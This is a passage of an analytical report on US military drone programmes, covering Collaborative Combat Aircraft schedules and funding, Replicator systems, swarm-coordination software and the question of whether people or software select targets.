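| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the proposed buying and service-like powers with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability, the first stage at which the command can do its job |

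Congress has to authorise the new command. If it does not pass the legislation, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. That might let much of the work go ahead, but a later secretary could easily withdraw those powers. In *Reshaping Defense*, Cancian (2026) expects all of Hegseth's September initiatives to face a long process.

The command's approved mission, which is mostly about supply and adaptation, is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win the cost exchange. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that West and Strasiser want frontline units to make more of the buying decisions and will measure success by how quickly a unit with a problem gets a working solution. This addresses one complaint about Replicator, that the Pentagon bought machines before deciding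 how to use them.

Critics worry that speed will come at the expense of oversight. Hegseth has suggested testing weapons on the battlefield where feasible. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says the purpose is "to cut out the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need" (quoted in Turse (2026), *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*). That goes too far for Drone Dominance, which requires a joint safety review of live munitions, or a waiver, before a Gauntlet. But a review of whether a warhead might explode early does not show whether the software can tell a soldier from a civilian. Burkardt described a 45-day cycle in which battlefield experience changes what a drone needs to do. At that pace, a software update could make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous before officials outside the unit had examined the change.

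The main operational change would be in who organises the drones. A four-star general could argue for sending thousands of them to one theatre instead of another, and could develop common tactics for a whole campaign. People would still make these decisions, and the published mission does not give software the authority to plan a campaign. The president and the defence secretary would still decide whether to go to war or escalate. The new careers in robotics would add people, although officers whose promotion depends on autonomous weapons may also press for wider use of them.

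Autonomy is more likely to reach higher levels of command through software that coordinates many drones than through the drones themselves. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes software that combines intelligence, keeps aircraft out of each other's way and assigns tasks to hundreds or thousands of machines. It predicts that this software will eventually make decisions at each stage from detecting a target to choosing the weapon. Those decisions would still be tactical within a single battle, but the same software could also set priorities across a theatre. The War Department has announced that the Pentagon's AI strategy includes "battle management agents", so such software could reach commanders whether or not Congress creates the new command.

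## Collaborative Combat Aircraft from requirement to production

The Air Force kept control of CCA while Hegseth moved most of the Pentagon's other drones into new offices, and CCA has kept to its schedule better than Replicator did. In April 2024 the Air Force said it would make a production decision in fiscal year 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and it did. That promise was easier to keep than Replicator's because the Air Force only had to choose an aircraft and order it by 2026, with operational units to follow towards the end of the decade.

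### From a multiplication to two aircraft

The notional 2023 figure of 1,000 CCA assumed two for each of about 500 fighters. Nobody had yet flown a CCA, so no exercise could show which ratio worked best.

In 2024 the Air Force hired five companies to design aircraft: Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. In April of that year it kept only Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft. Neither started from a blank sheet. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anduril had bought a company in 2023 that had already developed a large drone called Fury, and General Atomics based its bid on an experimental aircraft, the XQ-67A, which favoured endurance over speed. The YFQ-42A from General Atomics first flew on 27 August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. (The Y marks a prototype.)

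The only known crash in testing occurred on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A went down shortly after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Aviation Week (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*) that the autopilot was a new, high-performance one developed for the prototype. The failure was therefore in flight autonomy, not mission autonomy. General Atomics announced on 21 May that the YFQ-42A had returned to flight testing with a software fix.

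Less than four weeks later, on 17 June, the Air Force gave both companies contracts for final development and production. It had invited all five original bidders to compete again. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the service's fighter programmes, said the crash had played no part in the decision. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the contracts cover the first three production lots, but Helfrich did not say how the Air Force would divide them between the two companies. Later orders will depend partly on how fast each company delivers.

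The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says the contracts came four months ahead of schedule. The public schedule allowed for an award at any time in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, three and a half months after the award. The service seems to have counted the four months from about the last day of that fiscal year.

On 14 September Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, said aircraft had begun to come off both production lines. Eight days later Singsit (2026), in *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*, reported that the service had received a new FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The designation lacks the Y that marks a prototype, which suggests a production aircraft. General Atomics evidently began building before it had a production contract, since it can hardly have built the aircraft from nothing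 in three months, and its president said on the day of the award that manufacturing was "already well underway". Replicator's suppliers had been slower to expand, partly because the Pentagon would not tell them what it planned to order.

### Missile shots and a first large exercise

The Air Force ordered each aircraft into production before that aircraft had fired a missile. The YFQ-44A launched its first from under its wing in July 2026. In November the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, from its internal weapons bay. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that both shots, over the Mojave Desert, were at digital targets, which exist only as data. Such a test can show that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and that the launch system works, but it is much weaker evidence of how the aircraft would perform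 against an opponent who manoeuvres and jams.

Also in November, CCA flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics for fighting beyond visual range, using software from Shield AI, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

The first test in a larger operation is Emerald Flag, an exercise run from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported on 3 December that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown from Nevada to nearby Tyndall Air Force Base at the start of the month. The CCA were due to join older and newer crewed fighters in a mock attack on enemy air power. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations of the Air Force's CCA test unit, said in September that the exercise would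 be the first live trial of all the steps in a CCA mission, from start to finish. "It'll be small", he said. He expected pilots' trust in the machines to matter as much as whether the radio and the "target" button worked.

By 5 December the Air Force had published no results from the exercise. It has told DefenseScoop to expect only "limited details" afterward and will not say beforehand what it hopes to achieve, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the exercise went well.

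### Rising targets and very few aircraft

The Air Force's targets have counted different things, and they are not steps on one scale.

| Date of statement | Target | What the target counts | Aircraft delivered by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000, notional | Eventual fleet, no date | None |
| By 2024 | More than 100 | On order or delivered by 2029 | None |
| June 2026 | More than 150 | Bought by the end of the decade | Test aircraft only |
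| September 2026 | At least 500 | In service by 2032 | At least one production aircraft; no public total |

Officials still want about 1,000 CCAs in the long run. Trevithick describes the target of 500 as an increase over the service's recent plans. It would provide one CCA for each of the same 500 fighters, half the ratio assumed in 2023. It is also stricter than the 2024 target, because an aircraft "in service" needs a trained unit, while the earlier target would have counted aircraft that were only on order.

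No CCA is fielded in that sense. The number on contract is also uncertain because the Air Force has not published the size of the three lots. Some reports describe the June contracts as covering at least 150 aircraft, but Helfrich said more contracts for the first batch would follow.

If the service has 150 aircraft at the end of 2030 and 500 at the end of 2032, it will have to add 175 a year in 2031 and 2032. For comparison, its 2027 request covers 108 new aircraft of all other types, excluding the B-21 bomber, whose number it does not disclose. The two factories could spread the work by building more than 150 before 2031. Going from one aircraft in September 2026 to 500 at the end of 2032 at an even pace would mean building about 80 a year.

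Meink set a separate target of 500 by 2032 for the Massed Modular Aircraft, a cheaper successor to the MQ-9 Reaper, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Those drones do not count towards the CCA total.

### Three years of funding

| Fiscal year | Research and development | Procurement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $711.7 million | None | Approved |
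| 2026 | $827 million | $15 million requested | Research money approved |
| 2027 | About $1.37 billion | $996.5 million, plus $150 million in advance for 2028 | Requested |

The 2026 figure comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force May Miss Historic Budget Boom With Cautious Proposals, Expert Fears*. Most of it was extra money from the July 2025 spending law. Defense Daily gives $677 million from that law and $151 million from the regular budget. The Congressional Research Service lists the extra money under 2025, the year for which Congress passed it, while the Air Force counted it in 2026. Counting it in both years would overstate the programme's funding by almost $700 million.

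Published totals for 2027 also differ. Military Times (2026) gives $2.37 billion, or about $2.52 billion with the advance money it leaves out. The U.S. Air Force's *Budget request directs $338.8 billion to DAF* reports $2.7 billion, an increase of $1.7 billion, which implies about $1 billion for 2026. The Air Force's totals for both years are nearly $200 million higher than the budget lines in the table. The service may be including a related project in both years, though it does not name one.

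The 2027 request alone exceeds the $1.91 billion the Air Force had spent developing CCA since 2024. DefenseScoop still described the purchase money as a request on 1 December 2026, two months into the fiscal year. The Air Force had therefore signed production contracts before Congress provided most of the money for them, and a late budget could slow CCA much as one slowed Replicator.

The Air Force has announced a target of 500 aircraft, but Congress has not yet funded the first 50. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimates that the 2027 procurement money would buy around 40 aircraft at just under $25 million each. At $25 million, the other 460 would cost $11.5 billion. If the Air Force ordered them over the four budgets from 2028 to 2031, it would need almost $2.9 billion a year, nearly three times the 2027 figure.

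### Why CCA kept its schedule

Part of the contrast with Replicator comes from what each programme promised. About 22 months after its launch, Replicator had delivered hundreds of machines and had thousands on contract. CCA took 26 months to go from choosing two companies to awarding production contracts, and three months later it had at least one production aircraft. Replicator would have succeeded if Hicks had promised only to place orders within two years, and the Air Force would have failed by a wide margin if it had promised a hundred CCA in service by August 2026.

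There is no public independent review of CCA. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, assesses 12 Air Force programmes individually, but CCA is not among them. According to the report, the Pentagon's largest programmes that had reached initial operational capability took an average of 11 years from their start, and those still on the way are expected to take more than 12. CCA would take about six years, counting from the first contracts in 2024 to the end of the decade. That is roughly half the usual time, but the Air Force is less than halfway through that period and still has most of the fielding to do.

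The Air Force emphasises that it buys the aircraft and the mission software separately. Every supplier must follow A-GRA, the government-owned interface standard, so that one company's software can run on another's aircraft. The U.S. Air Force (2026) announced in February that it had validated this approach, which let the service order airframes before the software was ready. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI each have a six-month contract to improve their software, after which one or two of them will continue for another six months. A single winner must meet the standard for initial operational capability by summer 2027.

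The split thus protected the aircraft's schedule partly by giving the software a later one. If the software is late, the Air Force could own dozens of jets that fly well but cannot yet do their job, and could still say it had ordered them early. Replicator's experience also counts against this explanation, because the Defense Innovation Unit bought hulls and software separately for its drone boats, and poor communication between the two contributed to accidents. A common standard may have made the difference for CCA, but the harder test will come when the winning software has to run on both production aircraft.

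Having two suppliers reduced the risk. When the YFQ-42A stopped flying for six weeks, the Air Force still had a second design to test. But the production contracts came 15 weeks before the end of the fiscal year, so the Air Force could probably have absorbed the delay with only one design. Replicator made awards to more than 30 companies and still fell short of its goal. CCA's two companies could do the same job, whereas many of Replicator's suppliers made different machines and could not easily replace one another.

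CCA also benefited from the Air Force's support. The service asked for the money in its own budget, and its chief of staff, General Ken Wilsbach, defended CCA before Congress alongside the F-47, its next crewed fighter, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders outline readiness, modernization priorities in FY27 budget testimony*. Congress provided the $711.7 million for 2025 even though the Pentagon operated under a stopgap budget all year. Hicks, by contrast, had to find much of Replicator's money in the budgets of services that resented it. The Air Force's support largely explains CCA's steadier funding, but it cannot by itself explain the schedule. The Air Force also badly wants the T-7A trainer, which will replace a jet about 60 years old, yet GAO reports that the trainer's development tests will run into 2028 and 2029.

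Programmes deliver most reliably when their first requirements are modest. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, and that many of these struggled to deliver. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. The first CCA are similar, because both companies had earlier designs to work from and the Air Force asked mainly for an aircraft that could carry extra missiles. In their present form, they cannot refuel in flight. The autopilot, the newest part that we know about, caused the crash. Replicator fits the pattern too, since most of the machines that reached troops in large numbers were already in production.

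The Air Force could also take more chances because nobody sits in the aircraft. Helfrich said the response to the crash supported his decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense. In other words, he would rather lose a prototype in testing than discover the fault in a war. A fatal crash of a crewed prototype would probably have stopped flights for much longer than six weeks.

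The Air Force took a risk by ordering the CCA before either type had fired a missile or joined a large exercise. GAO warns in its assessment of the T-7A that heavy overlap between testing and production often leads to overruns and delays. If Emerald Flag reveals a fault in the airframe, the companies will have to correct aircraft already on the production line. A fault in the mission software would be cheaper to fix, and that is a better argument for buying the software separately than the speed of the June award.

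### Bases, maintenance and combat

In May 2025 the Air Force named Beale Air Force Base in California as its preferred home for the first CCA unit that could deploy at short notice. The Air Force intends to fight from many small, scattered airfields so that Chinese missiles cannot destroy its aircraft at a few large ones. Each airfield would need fuel, missiles, technicians and a way to control the drones. Portable control stations are still prototypes; five suppliers showed theirs in Ohio in August 2026 (U.S. Air Force, 2026).

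The aircraft also have to reach the western Pacific. Their flight from Nevada to Florida covered roughly 1,785 miles. California to Hawaii is about 2,400 miles, and Hawaii is less than halfway from California to Taiwan. Unless the aircraft can fly much farther than they have shown publicly, the Air Force will have to ship them or carry them in transport aircraft. The Congressional Research Service lists the storage and transport of hundreds of large drones among the questions for Congress. Even flights within the United States take special planning, because the Federal Aviation Administration restricts where uncrewed aircraft may fly. Trevithick and Altman think crewed aircraft must have escorted the four CCA to Florida.

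No squadron has yet had to keep CCA working for months with its own mechanics and spare parts. The plan to train operators mostly in simulators should reduce wear, but it will also give the Air Force less experience of what breaks. A jet that spends most of its life in storage has to start on the first day of a war, and short test flights provide little evidence that it will.

CCA have not flown in combat either. The evidence so far supports the claim that two companies can build uncrewed jets that fly and launch missiles. The Air Force has used simulations to estimate whether those jets make a force of fighters more likely to win, but the first live test of this was only beginning in December 2026.

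### Increment 2 and the other services

In December 2025 the Air Force disclosed that nine companies, which it would not name, had contracts to refine a "broad spectrum" of concepts for Increment 2, its second batch of CCA, according to Breaking Defense. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted soon afterwards that the service had not clearly explained how this batch would differ from the first. In late July 2026 Helfrich said the work would last about ten more months and produce roughly six designs, after which the Air Force would award contracts for prototypes (DefenseScoop (2026)). All of the more than 20 companies in the supplier pool, not only these nine, can compete for the next phase, Aviation Today reports, and Helfrich told Janes that newcomers might join later. If the Air Force chooses its prototypes in mid-2027 and again takes 26 months to reach production contracts, it will sign them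 in about August 2029. Increment 2 could then add some aircraft by 2032, but most of the 500 would have to be the two existing types.

The Navy and the Marine Corps started their own CCA programmes in 2025, according to IDGA's *One Year On*, and the Army has since shown interest. Defense.info's *An Update on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes the Air Force as setting the pace. The Marines have chosen a version of the Kratos MQ-58 Valkyrie and expect the first to arrive in 2029, according to reporting that Trevithick and Altman cite. The Navy wants a much cheaper aircraft than the Air Force does and has said its plans will not wait for its next crewed fighter, the F/A-XX. The Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force are working on common controls so that one service can hand a drone to another in flight, for instance when a Navy drone from a carrier comes within reach of an Air Force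 pilot.

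## What Replicator's systems and swarm software do without a person

Officials called all of Replicator's machines autonomous, a label that could cover anything from hovering steadily to choosing what to attack. The machines are easier to compare if an attack is divided into five functions: navigating to an area, searching it, recognising a possible target, tracking it and striking it. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon whose software performs all five is still semi-autonomous if a person selects the target before the strike.

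### The drones and boats

U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous Capabilities* (2024), the official announcement of the second batch, describes the role of each system it names but doesn't specify who selects the targets. For that, we have to rely on budget papers and the makers' own statements.

The evidence is clearest for the Switchblade 600. The Army's budget papers class the family of weapons it belongs to as semi-autonomous, so a soldier selects the target. But in the newer Block 2 version, software may do much of the work of navigating and recognising targets.

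The Altius-600 is harder to classify. The Marine Corps bought the armed version to strike targets beyond the operator's line of sight, so the operator depends on the drone's sensors and radio link. Anduril's statements do not make clear whether the operator always makes the final decision. The commandant of the Marine Corps called the purchase a way to "experiment", so the Marines may not have settled on one procedure.

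The Ghost-X and C-100 do reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition for Army infantry companies. Target acquisition means finding and locating something accurately enough for another weapon to hit it. Neither drone attacks anything in this role, so neither is an autonomous weapon, however well its software searches or tracks. But their payloads are interchangeable, and if a unit fitted one with an explosive, whether it counted as an autonomous weapon would depend on whether a person or the software selected the target.

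An unarmed reconnaissance drone can also become part of an autonomous weapon. Suppose a Ghost-X's software recognises a truck, a computer passes the location to a loitering munition, and the munition strikes without anyone having chosen that truck. The two machines have then selected a target together, even if neither could have done so alone.

Little is public about the boats. The Pentagon kept the second batch's maritime systems secret, along with some low-cost long-range strike weapons. The Navy wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, which involves navigating and keeping formation. The known trials and accidents involved the same functions. They don't show that any boat selected a target, but they don't rule out that some could.

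### How the swarm software is meant to work

In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) chose seven companies to build prototype software, as Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024) reported. Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground and IoT/AI were to build software that keeps different machines connected, under a program called ORIENT. Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero were to build software that lets the machines divide a task among themselves, under Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT). According to Breaking Defense, 119 companies had submitted proposals for ORIENT and 132 for ACT. DIU did not disclose what the contracts were worth.

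ORIENT addressed the Pacific Fleet's need to link hundreds or even thousands of machines across great distances at sea (DiNardo (2024), in *DIU seeks unmanned solutions to solve swarming network challenges at sea*). Aalyria describes its part as joining long-distance communications to local mesh networks, in which each machine can pass on its neighbours' messages. If a boat loses its satellite link, a second boat can relay its position report. Jamming reduces how much data gets through, but a position report needs far less capacity than live video, so an operator may still know where the machines are after losing the video feed.

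The ACT software starts from the commander's task, the positions and condition of the machines, and their sensor reports. DIU asked for software that could set priorities between missions, manage communications and merge detections from different sensors, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Solicits Tech Proposals for Autonomous Collaborative Teaming*. Detections need merging because two drones may report the same truck at slightly different positions. If the software counts it as two trucks, it may send two machines where one would do. The operator never learns about the second truck if the software merges two separate trucks into one.

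The software then assigns tasks to the machines. Suppose drone A can reach the northern half of a search area in 10 minutes and the southern half in 12, while drone B needs 11 minutes for the north and 30 for the south. If A goes north because it is closer, B takes 30 minutes to reach the south. If A goes south and B goes north, both halves have a drone after 12 minutes. Ten drones can be assigned to ten areas, one each, in 3,628,800 ways. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s how to find the best assignment without checking them all, so assigning drones from a fixed list of travel times is not the main difficulty.

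The list keeps changing as the enemy shoots down a drone, a battery runs low, or a sensor detects something more urgent. If the radio also fails, A and B may work from different information and both fly north. The two efforts therefore depend on each other, because the machines need a network to agree on a new plan and a way to continue without one. Anduril said its Lattice software would coordinate thousands of machines even without communications or satellite navigation, according to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024). With no link at all, each machine would have to rely on its existing instructions and its own sensors.

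The operator sees the fleet, the merged detections and progress on the task. DIU wanted an interface for managing hundreds of vehicles and planning their missions. L3Harris was to supply a user interface, work on collaborative autonomy and act as systems integrator, according to Army Technology's *US DIU awards software contracts for Replicator initiative*. Kumar said at the time that DIU needed government-owned architectures so that it could upgrade the software and adapt it to many kinds of machine, some of which might need hardware changes first.

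None of this necessarily means that the software selects the targets. The same program could assign drones to three tanks that an operator has marked, or to whatever targets it finds and ranks in an area.

### What the software did in trials

DIU wanted to coordinate hundreds or thousands of machines. Public accounts of American trials describe much smaller groups.

| Trial | Machines | What happened | Source |
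|---|---|---|---|
| Navy SWARM events | About a dozen boats | Very simple naval manoeuvres | Defense One |
| Army EDGE23 | Several uncrewed aircraft | One soldier used Lattice to find, identify and destroy a missile site | Anduril, in Defense One |
| Pacific Fleet exercise 24.1 | More than a dozen uncrewed systems and data feeds | Navy operators connected them through Lattice | Anduril, in Defense One |
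| Navy boat trials, July 2025 | Boats from two makers | One stalled and another ran over it | Reuters |
| Swarm Forge, January 2026 | Four drones | Struck three simulated tanks within seconds | Breaking Defense |

The first row comes from Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), which adds that another Navy project, LOCUST, used choreographed manoeuvres. Flying many drones in choreographed manoeuvres does not test whether they can divide a task when something unexpected happens. Anduril's claims about the Army and Pacific Fleet trials are more relevant, though the company was describing its own product. Its Pacific Fleet total also counts data feeds, so there may have been fewer vehicles than the total implies.

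All these groups fall short of the roughly 30 machines at which Kumar thought coordination becomes much harder. One reason it becomes harder is that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of machines. Twelve boats form 66 pairs that might collide or duplicate each other's work, 30 form 435, and 1,000 form almost half a million. Software can ignore pairs that are far apart, but success with a dozen boats is still weak evidence that it can coordinate a thousand. Indo-Pacific Command has held live exercises in secret, and these may have been larger. The Congressional Research Service wrote in January 2026 that swarming would probably need further advances in artificial intelligence, networked communications or both.

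The Swarm Forge experiment of 8 January 2026 came closest to a coordinated attack, with one leader drone directing three expendable ones. Accounts differ on who chose the targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit", according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). But Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, said a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

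The swarm was semi-autonomous if Auterion is right, but it was an autonomous weapon, at least against simulated targets, if the narrator meant that the leader drone chose the tanks itself. Auterion's account is more specific, and "identify" can mean finding an object that a person has already designated. A viewer could not tell the difference from the video alone, which lasts less than 90 seconds.

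### Giving orders in plain English

Five days after that experiment, DIU, the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group opened a competition worth up to $100 million for software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The software would turn a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for a mixed fleet, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Companies had until 25 January to apply, and those selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days. The tests would get harder over about six months, and any company that failed one would be eliminated.

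The guidance for companies includes sample orders. One, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", puts boats in a diagonal formation and delegates only steering and spacing to the software. Another tells craft to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software then has to recognise a threat, which takes more judgement than keeping formation, but the order does not authorise an attack. Adding a few words to let the craft attack any threat that crossed the line would also delegate target selection.

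OpenAI joined two defence companies in the competition, but only to convert voice commands into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Its technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. Translation errors could still cause harm. If someone orders boats to search a harbour and stay out of the ferry channel, and the translation omits the second instruction, the boats may enter the channel even if every other part of the system works perfectly.

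The guidance also requires the orchestrator to work with intermittent communications and give operators a realistic picture of what the machines are doing, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator who mistakes a boat's last reported position for its current one may believe that an order to stop will reach it. A useful display would show how old the report is and what the boat will do until contact returns, though it would still be unclear how many boats one person can properly watch.

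Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted commanders to state the desired effects, limits, timing and priorities, and let the software work out the individual steps. Such an order could in principle cover a campaign, such as keeping a strait closed for two weeks, but the sample orders are much narrower and clearly tactical. DIU's aim of coordinating machines "at the fleet level" refers to how many machines the software would handle. Achieving it would not by itself shift an operational decision to a computer.

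Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI also entered the contest. Google's submission was successful, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

The department has not announced a winner of the competition, which was originally planned to last six months and should have ended by about August. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department said on 19 November 2026 it would publish the results when the competition was complete. The department has not said how many machines the finalists controlled, how often the software misinterpreted an order, or what happened when communications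 failed.

### How much of the fleet was autonomous

No public evidence shows that any machine Replicator delivered was used as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Of the four drones that officials confirmed, two are for reconnaissance, one, the Switchblade, is semi-autonomous according to the Army's documents, and the other, the Altius, could be either semi-autonomous or autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons probably made up a large part of the early deliveries, since Switchblades seem to have accounted for much of what had arrived by June 2025.

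Admiral Paparo told an event in November 2024 that he would want a system "on full auto" if ballistic missiles were approaching his unit, but would conduct a complex attack very carefully "because you're taking lives", Defense One reported. His command was Replicator's main customer, and the confirmed munitions are for attack, where he wanted people to keep control. He was describing how he would use such weapons, though, so his remarks don't show what their software could do.

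Replicator may have included some autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has not disclosed what the secret boats and long-range weapons can do, how many of each it bought, or whether units received the ACT software as more than a prototype. Hicks and Sherman write that the Replicator team decided never to make some details public. Even a full list of purchases would not show whether the Altius operates as an autonomous weapon, because that also depends on which software settings the Marines use and what their operators must approve before a strike.

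## What the wingman software does in flight

The Air Force has said more about how people and software share the work in CCA than the Pentagon has about most of Replicator's machines. Its accounts contain few measurements, and many details come from the companies that sell the software, but they are specific enough to show how an order gets from a pilot to an aircraft.

### Flight software, mission software and the standard between them

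A CCA has separate software for flight autonomy and mission autonomy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). If a pilot orders a patrol, the mission software works out the position and height the aircraft should fly to. The flight software then adjusts the engine and control surfaces to get it there.

Flight software has to suit one aircraft's weight, shape and engine, and a mistake in it can destroy the aircraft, as the autopilot error did in April 2026. Mission software can leave those matters to the flight software beneath it. Colonel Helfrich says in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) that the two are separate so that engineers can update or replace the mission software without touching the safety-critical part.

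The A-GRA standard defines how the mission program and the autopilot exchange information. Roughly, a mission program can get position, fuel and sensor reports from any compliant aircraft and send back requests to turn or climb, in a format that every supplier uses. The program's developers do not need to know how another company's autopilot works.

The clearest demonstration came in February 2026. According to Anduril, in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026), a YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a preset location, where Shield AI's program, Hivemind, took over for a series of test points. Anduril's program, Lattice, then repeated them on the same flight. Engineers had already run Hivemind with a simulated aircraft and with real hardware connected to a simulation.

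That flight showed two programs working on one aircraft, but it did not show the same program working on both types of CCA. In the February tests, Hivemind flew on the YFQ-44A, and Sidekick, a program from Collins Aerospace, flew on the YFQ-42A. Hivemind had, however, run on several other aircraft, including General Atomics' MQ-20 drone and an Airbus helicopter.

A-GRA cannot make the aircraft or programs equally good. A mission program can request an infrared image, but a jet without an infrared sensor cannot provide one. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCA in combat. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* that the aircraft and programs are "not equal" and that his unit would look for the strengths of each.

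### Test flights and who gave the orders

Sidekick controlled the YFQ-42A for more than four hours in February 2026. An operator switched the software on from a ground console and sent it commands, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). General Atomics described the accuracy as high, which is hard to judge without knowing the commands or the size of the errors.

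Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) says the company's program handled changes to the mission in flight and some "initial operational behaviors". Anduril called the test points representative of future missions. Neither company said who sent the changes or what would have counted as a failure. Jensen has compared testing mission software to training a student pilot, who learns to hold position and avoid traffic before trying complex tactics. By that comparison, the February flights were probably still an early stage of testing.

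Pilots first practised giving commands from a cockpit using the MQ-20 as a stand-in. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In February 2026, an F-22 pilot had the MQ-20 fly combat air patrols and engage simulated threats, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*.

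Crewed fighters flew beside both real CCA that summer, but the fighter pilots did not control the drones. In early October, an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A. The drone's software flew the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The Air Force plans to pair CCA with the F-22 before any other fighter. Its proposed 2026 budget, quoted by The War Zone, included money for F-22 kits of tablets, cables and software updates.

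The first CCA formation flight took place on 26 October 2026, and Shield AI announced it in November, according to Comoglio's *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (2026). Stassis reports that Hivemind flew several aircraft and used tactics for fighting beyond visual range, where pilots rely on radar and missiles because they cannot see their opponents.

This moved CCA testing into collaborative autonomy, since several aircraft had to stay clear of each other while carrying out a shared tactic. But a formation that flies a rehearsed tactic well may still cope badly when an opponent does something unexpected, and the announcement is much better evidence of the first ability than the second.

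### One air-to-air task, step by step

An F-22 pilot might be leading two CCA when an enemy fighter appears 60 miles away. Before the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, the Air Force had tested the parts of such a mission only separately.

| Step | What happens in the example | How far testing had got |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The pilot uses a tablet to send both CCA ahead to block the fighter's path | Flown, with one CCA |
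| Route and formation | The software chooses a course, height and spacing for each CCA | Formation flown; detours around no-fly zones claimed by Shield AI |
| Sensor sharing | The aircraft exchange what they detect, and the software combines reports of the same fighter | One CCA received data on a simulated target; combining reports from several is still an aim |
| Proposed shot | The software works out which CCA is better placed and suggests it to the pilot | Absent from the published accounts of the missile tests |
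| Approval | The pilot orders that CCA to attack | Flown, with a simulated target |
| Weapon release | The software completes the firing sequence and launches the missile | Flown with live missiles and simulated targets |

The July 2026 missile test covered several of these steps. Anduril told Breaking Defense that Lattice took in a target track, a running record of a target's position and movement (*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). An operator then ordered the aircraft to attack, and it fired. The operator was probably on the ground, because no fighter pilot controlled a CCA until October.

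The target was digital, so nobody had to find it. General Wilsbach said the missile "was tracking the target", which presumably means it followed the simulated data, since there was no aircraft for its radar to detect. Trevithick (2026) reports in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* that Turkish and Australian drones had already fired at real target drones in December 2025.

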